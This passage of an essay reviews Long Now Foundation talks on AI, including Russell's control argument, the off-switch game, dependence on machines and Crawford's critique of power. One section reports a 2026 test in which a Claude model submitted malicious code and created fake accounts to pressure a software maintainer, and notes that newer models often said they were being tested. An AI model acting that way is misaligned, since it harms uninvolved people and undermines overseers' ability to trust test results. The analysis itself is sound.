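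From this he concluded that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, should leave room for "productive dis-alignments". He agreed that an AI should do what its user asks and should not help to make chemical weapons. But he thought people would learn nothing from AI built to match present human values in everything, and he called the slot machine the peak of human-centred design. His examples don't quite show that machines with different aims would do people good. A telescope and a climate model give people true but unwelcome information, and an AI could do that while sharing its users' aims.

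Bratton imagined 80 billion artificial minds of roughly human level alongside 8 billion people, and said that people would then have to rethink the idea of a society from first principles. He ended with James Lovelock, who wrote shortly before his death that machine intelligence might succeed life as we know it. Lovelock did not grieve over this, and neither did Bratton, who called it "the happiest news possible" that the evolution of intelligence does not peak with humans. Bratton denied, without giving an argument, that this made people irrelevant or replaceable.

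### Agüera y Arcas and growth by merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas did offer an argument, in September 2025, and he based it on biology. As the transcript on Reboil records, he started from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out around 1950 what a machine would need to build a copy of itself: a tape of instructions, a device that carries them out and a device that copies the tape. Cells turned out to have all three. Agüera y Arcas concluded that life is computational by nature, and then described an experiment on how it might begin:

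1. Fill 8,192 tapes with 64 random bytes each. Only one byte in 32 is an instruction in a very simple programming language, and the rest do nothing.
2. Pick two tapes at random, join them end to end and run the result as a program.
3. Separate them, put them back and repeat.

At first about two operations ran each time. After millions of rounds the number jumped into the thousands, and programs that copied themselves had taken over. This happened even without random mutations. Agüera y Arcas explained the result by symbiogenesis, the merging of separate living things into one. Tiny fragments that could copy themselves joined into larger ones, and those joined again. The biologist Lynn Margulis had championed symbiogenesis and had shown that mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, descend from free-living bacteria.

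He applied the same pattern to intelligence. Nobody can transplant an organ or go to the Moon alone, so what we call human intelligence is already collective. It also includes crops, cattle and steam engines, without which most people now alive would not exist. He considered language models as much a part of us as anything else, because they learned from text that people put online.

The experiment is good evidence that complexity can grow by merger in a simple artificial world, but it can't show that a merger of people and AI would go well. The tapes' instructions could already change bytes elsewhere, so the means of copying were present from the start. Successful programs also wrote over the tapes that failed to copy themselves.

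The two speakers had ties to each other and to the industry. Bratton was a visiting researcher in the Google group that Agüera y Arcas had founded, his programme published Agüera y Arcas's book, and he hosted the September talk. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for their view than agreement between strangers would be. Anthropic was the lead sponsor of the 2025 series, but nothing shows that it influenced what anyone said, and Kate Crawford, who criticises computing's use of physical resources, spoke in the same year.

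In early 2026 the designer Indy Johar described intelligence as "a conversational field", a capacity for coordination across species and systems, according to the Long Now Foundation's podcast notes. Thurston, who was paired with Agüera y Arcas for the Templeton-funded evening in October, writes about interdependence as an Indigenous principle. The foundation advertised that event with the claim that in nature dominance is the exception and symbiosis the rule. For "Entangled Intelligences" in November, it announced a larger and more varied group, including the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who had worked with Kelly on what evidence would reveal an intelligence in the internet, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has long attacked the idea of an online hive mind.

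### Do the parts fare well?

Even if people and machines do form one intelligence, people could be worse off, because a system can benefit from harming its parts. A healthy human body, for example, kills billions of its own cells every day and is better off for it.

Kelly replied that people would be worth keeping. Humans used to wipe out other species without a thought, he said, but now they protect them and even try to revive them, because each one holds billions of years of learning. He argued that a larger intelligence would want many kinds of mind for the same reason. His own examples count against him, though, because the change in attitude came too late for some species. He said that hunters had destroyed the large animals of North America, and that humans had "probably murdered" most of the competing intelligences.

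When an audience member asked what holos wants, Kelly said it would take all the money, energy and brainpower it could get to become more complex. He trusted this because he thought evolution tends towards progress. Joseph Reagle notes in his review *What Technology Wants* that Kelly concedes this view is unorthodox. An essay in The Common Reader put the odds that an innovation will improve things at fifty-fifty at best.

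Agüera y Arcas answered that more complex cells did not replace bacteria, and that animals' guts gave bacteria new places to live. He added, "I don't want to sound too Pollyanna," and mentioned die-offs, collapses and aggressive symbioses. This is a fair answer to the fear of extinction. But enormous numbers of individual bacteria died even though bacteria survived as a group, and most people care what happens to individuals.

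Hillis addressed the question most directly by asking whether a cell is better off in a body. He answered that "it's a mixed bag, but generally they are", though he pointed out that most cells had to give up reproducing. Alison Gopnik argued at the same meeting that people became healthier and safer after factories and large corporations arrived. The physicist Seth Lloyd replied that between 1730 and 1850 the average English person's life expectancy, nutrition and height had declined. Both can be right, since the gains came later and went largely to the descendants of the people who had lived through the decline.

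Whether people do better this time depends partly on whether they have a say. In 2014, Kelly said he expected some form of world government, but complained that nobody had ever asked him to vote on the World Bank. He said no one knew how to run a representative democracy for nine billion people, because it was unclear who decides who decides. His only solution was to start unfairly and work towards fairness.

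## Control, dependence and power

Long Now speakers raised three worries about people losing control over a technology, mostly in separate talks. A machine may pursue something people never wanted, people may come to rely on it so heavily that they can't refuse it, or its owners may use it at other people's expense.

### Russell's argument about control

The fullest discussion of control took place at "Possible Minds", held at the SFJAZZ Center in San Francisco in February 2019. The main written records are short excerpts published by the foundation and the notes in steve.blog's *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019). The blogger argued with Stuart Russell about one of Russell's examples.

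Russell's central claim appears in the Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine*: that purpose has to be the one people really want, "otherwise we're toast". He was adapting a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. Russell has explained the reasoning more fully in writing. According to Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, AI has always followed a "standard model" in which people give a system a fixed, known objective. That essay and his *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* support an argument in four steps:

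1. A machine pursues the objective that people give it.
2. The objective is incomplete, because nobody can write down everything that people care about.
3. The machine will sacrifice whatever the objective omits. A car told only to reach the airport quickly has no reason to spare pedestrians.
4. A more capable machine can do more of this harm. It may also gather resources and block attempts to interfere, since both help it to reach its objective.

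None of this requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He and three colleagues worked out one benefit of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of costing the user 10. It has three options:

- act without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
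- switch itself off: 0
- propose the action and let the user stop it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by leaving the off switch in the user's hands, but only if it is unsure whether the action is good. A machine certain that the action is good expects a value of 10 whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by keeping the switch working. The result also depends on users knowing what is good for them and pressing the switch at the right times.

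Russell's main example that evening was social media. A feed built to get clicks can show users what they already like, but it can also change the users so that they click more. "It is changing you to make you more predictable," he said, and he thought people with extreme views were the easiest to predict. If a moderate reader clicks on five items in ten and a committed partisan on nine, a program rewarded for clicks over many months does better by turning moderates into partisans. Russell said that such an algorithm had "destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy" with 50 lines of code.

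That was a wild exaggeration, and the mechanism is uncertain. A program trained only to predict the next click isn't rewarded for changing anyone, though it may do so by accident. Experiments on real feeds have given mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election cut their time on the apps but did not measurably change how polarised they were. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2025 that people whose X feeds were reordered to show fewer hostile political posts for ten days felt slightly warmer towards the other party. Neither experiment establishes Russell's claim that a program pushes people to extremes because extremists are easier to predict.

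### Gopnik, Brooks and the case for lower expectations

Alison Gopnik and Rodney Brooks both thought people overestimated AI. On stage, Gopnik said that deep learning was good at finding statistical patterns in huge data sets but had limited ability to think up new ideas. She also said that three- and four-year-olds work out causes better than the best scientists.

Gopnik gave her evidence in her chapter of *Possible Minds*, which Smithsonian magazine published as *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*. A spam filter learns from millions of labelled messages that, for example, mentioning both Nigeria and a million dollars indicates spam. Gopnik once received an invitation to publish in a journal of clinical biology, with none of the usual signs of spam. She suspected it at once, because she knew that spammers exploit greed, that some legitimate journals now charge authors, and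 that her work was nothing like clinical biology. She needed only one example, while the filter needs millions, because she had an idea of how such messages come about.

Children learn in both ways. Gopnik's laboratory gives them a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects are on it. Researchers show them that two red blocks make it work, but a green block and a yellow block together don't. Children of 18 months work out that the two objects must match, and will then choose two of the same shape. Children also experiment through play and judge how far to trust what other people tell them. Gopnik wrote that the best AI would be unable to compete with an average four-year-old until researchers understood this kind of learning.

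The remark about new ideas has held up poorly, given OpenAI's mathematics results in 2026. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had warned, in a written contribution to a related meeting recorded in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, that descriptions of what AI "cannot do" were "dated almost before they are uttered". Gopnik's point about learning from few examples has held up better, because language models still train on far more text than any child hears. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she discussed her later view that AI, like writing or libraries, is a way for people to use what others know.

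When a person does one task well, observers can usually guess what else that person can do. Brooks warned that people often make the same guess about AI, where it fails. Likewise, a program that fails at something easy may still be dangerous at something else. Brooks also noted that machine learning uses far more energy than a child does, but that copying the result takes almost no energy. Each copy has the original's flaws as well as its skills.

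Neither of them really answered Russell's example. Comparing machines with four-year-olds matters for predicting when machines might outthink people in general, but a feed can change its users with only a simple program and a very large audience.

Daniel Suarez had built a talk on that idea eleven years earlier. In *Daemon*, Suarez (2008) argued that "bots", simple programs running on their own, were already taking over. They calculated the credit scores used to decide who got a mortgage, read number plates, and reported drivers with unpaid fines. In *Weak AI Will Win*, Jonathan Stray concluded from the talk that people could lose control well before anything on the internet became conscious. Suarez feared that automation would let a few people run society while everyone else had no say in important decisions. In the worst case, not even those few would be in charge, for instance if the only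 person with the password to a company's bot died.

Paul Saffo's *Daniel Suarez, "Daemon"* (2008), the foundation's blog version of this talk's summary, has Saffo's byline but credits the text to Peter Schwartz, another futurist, rather than to Brand. It includes a forecast that bots would be the majority of internet users by 2010. Measured by traffic, this was roughly right, since the security firm Incapsula counted 51% of website visits as automated in 2012. Suarez's remedy was a new, encrypted internet open only to people who could prove they were human. But whoever ran the checks could shut people out, which is close to the power he feared.

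### Misaligned behaviour in 2026

Russell's worry now rests on evidence from testing as well as thought experiments. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. When the institute's staff replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

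This fits the third step of Russell's argument, in which a machine pursues its task at the expense of everything else, but it fits the second step less well. When the institute asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so it had the information that Russell feared would be missing but did not act on it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect that they were better at detecting tests.

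In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and training. On this view, the limits that Gopnik and Brooks described protect people, but the protection weakens as the models improve.

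Sterling had looked for ways to slow a dangerous technology, whereas Genevieve Bell, in *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2020), assumed that AI would spread through physical systems and asked how that could happen responsibly and sustainably. She had founded an institute at the Australian National University to work on this question, and thought that acting early could avoid repeating some of the damage done by previous technological leaps. She wanted people to start creating for a world 30 years away, with a different climate. Her published statement lists prosperity, equality and sustainability as goals, but gives no way to choose between them when they conflict.

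### Dependence on machines

Gopnik also predicted at "Possible Minds" that AI would profoundly change humanity without people noticing, according to another Long Now Foundation excerpt. Such changes are hard to resist, and several speakers at The Interval worried about them more than about an out-of-control machine.

The foundation describes *The Quest for Common Ground Between Humans and Robots* (Markoff, 2015) only briefly, but John Markoff explained his position in a GeekWire interview about the book behind the talk. He distinguished AI researchers, who build machines to do what people do, from researchers in human–computer interaction, who start from the person and ask what would help. In the 1960s the two groups had separate laboratories near Stanford University, led by John McCarthy and Douglas Engelbart respectively. Markoff wanted engineers to use AI to help people instead of replacing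 them. He did not assume that obedient machines would be harmless, and in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* (Markoff, 2015) he recalled the philosopher Hegel's view that slavery dehumanises the master as well as the slave.

Self-driving cars complicate the choice between assisting people and replacing them, because in this case partial help looked more dangerous than replacement. A car that drives itself most of the time must sometimes return control to a person who has stopped paying attention, which engineers call the handoff problem. When Google let employees try such a car, some stopped watching the road, and the company decided to aim for cars that need no driver.

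*The Loop* (Ward, 2019) was about what happens to people who get help from AI. The foundation advertised the talk with three questions. If AI writes our favourite music, will people forget how to write it? If an AI coach stops divorced parents from arguing by text, can they get along without the coach? If studios make only the films that AI matches to past hits, will audiences see the same thing over and over?

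In the loop, a program finds patterns in people's past choices and offers them more of the same. They choose from what it offers, and the program learns from those choices, so their options narrow even if nobody intends it. In a later interview, The Creative Process' *How AI is Reshaping Reality, Creativity & Our Future*, Ward feared that within 20 years people would lack the "internal compass" they once had, as automated systems decided who got a job, a loan or bail.

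Ward's questions cover two harms, the loss of a skill and the loss of variety, and there is now some evidence for both. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the drop. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, describes an experiment in which writers who could get ideas from a language model produced short stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike.

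Two speakers in 2025 were more hopeful because of their own experience of working with AI. According to the Long Now Foundation, K Allado-McDowell's interest began in 2015 with "trippysquirrel.jpg", a picture of a squirrel melting into a dog and a slug. Researchers had made it by running an image-recognition network in reverse so that it generated images. Allado-McDowell later led a Google programme for artists and made novels and operas with AI. Allado-McDowell admitted that cheap image models also produce vast amounts of "AI slop". The title of their 2020 book *Pharmako-AI*, written with the language model GPT-3, alludes to a Greek word that can mean both drug and cure.

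In *Inspired by Intelligence*, Kim Carson (2025) described AI as a mirror that can remind people who they are. Carson, who uses personalised chatbots as creative partners, said that society needs "more imagination" rather than more optimisation. She thought AI could help people regain control over their lives as well as automate their work.

Both talks are good evidence that a skilled adult can work with AI without becoming passive. But Allado-McDowell and Carson chose their tools and could stop using them. Someone whose loan application goes through an automated system has no such choice, and a child who has always had help with writing may never develop the skill needed to work well with AI. The speakers' experiences don't rebut Doshi and Hauser's finding either, because each writer in that experiment could truthfully have said that the AI had helped. Carson's image of the mirror even fits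 Ward's argument, since a mirror can only show what is already in front of it.

According to the Long Now Foundation, Ian McEwan told an audience member at his 2019 talk on his novel *Machines Like Me* that trust in lifelike machines will be complete when people stop asking them "Are you real?" By that test, people could trust a machine completely just because they were used to it, even if it didn't deserve their trust.

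In *The New Breed*, Kate Darling (2021) expected robots to supplement people's skills and relationships, as animals have done in farming, transport, war and family life. The comparison is useful because nobody expects a horse to replace its rider. But a horse has no manufacturer that can change its behaviour after the sale, so the comparison is little help in understanding the companies that make the robots.

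### Crawford on power

Kate Crawford spoke about those companies and their predecessors in *Mapping Empires* (Crawford, 2025), which placed AI in a 500-year history of technology and power. The talk drew on *Calculating Empires*, a huge diagram of that history that she made with the researcher Vladan Joler. She called the diagram "a visual manifesto" in an episode of the Knowing Machines Podcast, also titled *Calculating Empires*. In 2018 the two had traced the mining, labour, energy and waste behind a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Crawford criticises the industry while working for Microsoft's research division.

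She used the term "metabolic rift" for a system that takes out more than it puts back, and gave two examples from the nineteenth century. The German chemist Justus von Liebig accused modern farming of robbing the soil, because farmers shipped crops to distant cities and the nutrients never came back. Her second example was gutta-percha, a rubber-like latex from trees in Southeast Asia. The physicist Michael Faraday recommended it as electrical insulation, and it made undersea telegraph cables possible. Collectors felled the trees to get it, and each tree gave only a few hundred grams. The historian John Tully has estimated that the cables required tens of millions of trees. London and other imperial capitals got fast messages, while much of the harm fell on people in the forests.

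The comparison with AI works best for physical resources. Data centres need electricity, water and metals, often from places that get little of the profit. The scale is still modest. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI accounted for only part of that. The comparison works less well for data, because a writer whose book goes into a training set still has the book, whereas a felled tree is gone. The writer's complaint is more about fairness than depletion, since the writer may lose income and had no say.

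Artificial fertiliser replaced the lost nutrients and plastic replaced gutta-percha, so someone who shares Kelly's optimism could answer that both of her rifts closed. But the fertiliser industry runs largely on natural gas, so it exchanged one kind of extraction for another, and plastic arrived decades after the forests had gone. Agüera y Arcas's claim that mergers often benefit both sides has the same difficulty, because colonial trade was also a form of interdependence.

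Crawford's worry would remain even if Russell's were resolved. A machine that does exactly what its owner wants gives the owner more power, and the owner may be a bank, an army or a government. Russell's remedy raises the question of whose wishes the machine should learn when people disagree. Learning those wishes by watching people would also require a lot of the kind of surveillance that alarmed Suarez.

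In the closing questions, Kelly asked Crawford what responsible, non-extractive AI might look like. The foundation's written summary includes his question but not her answer. By her definition, such a system would have to put back as much as it takes. Engineers could get partway there with renewable power and recycled metals, but a company that achieved this could still decide by itself who gets a loan.
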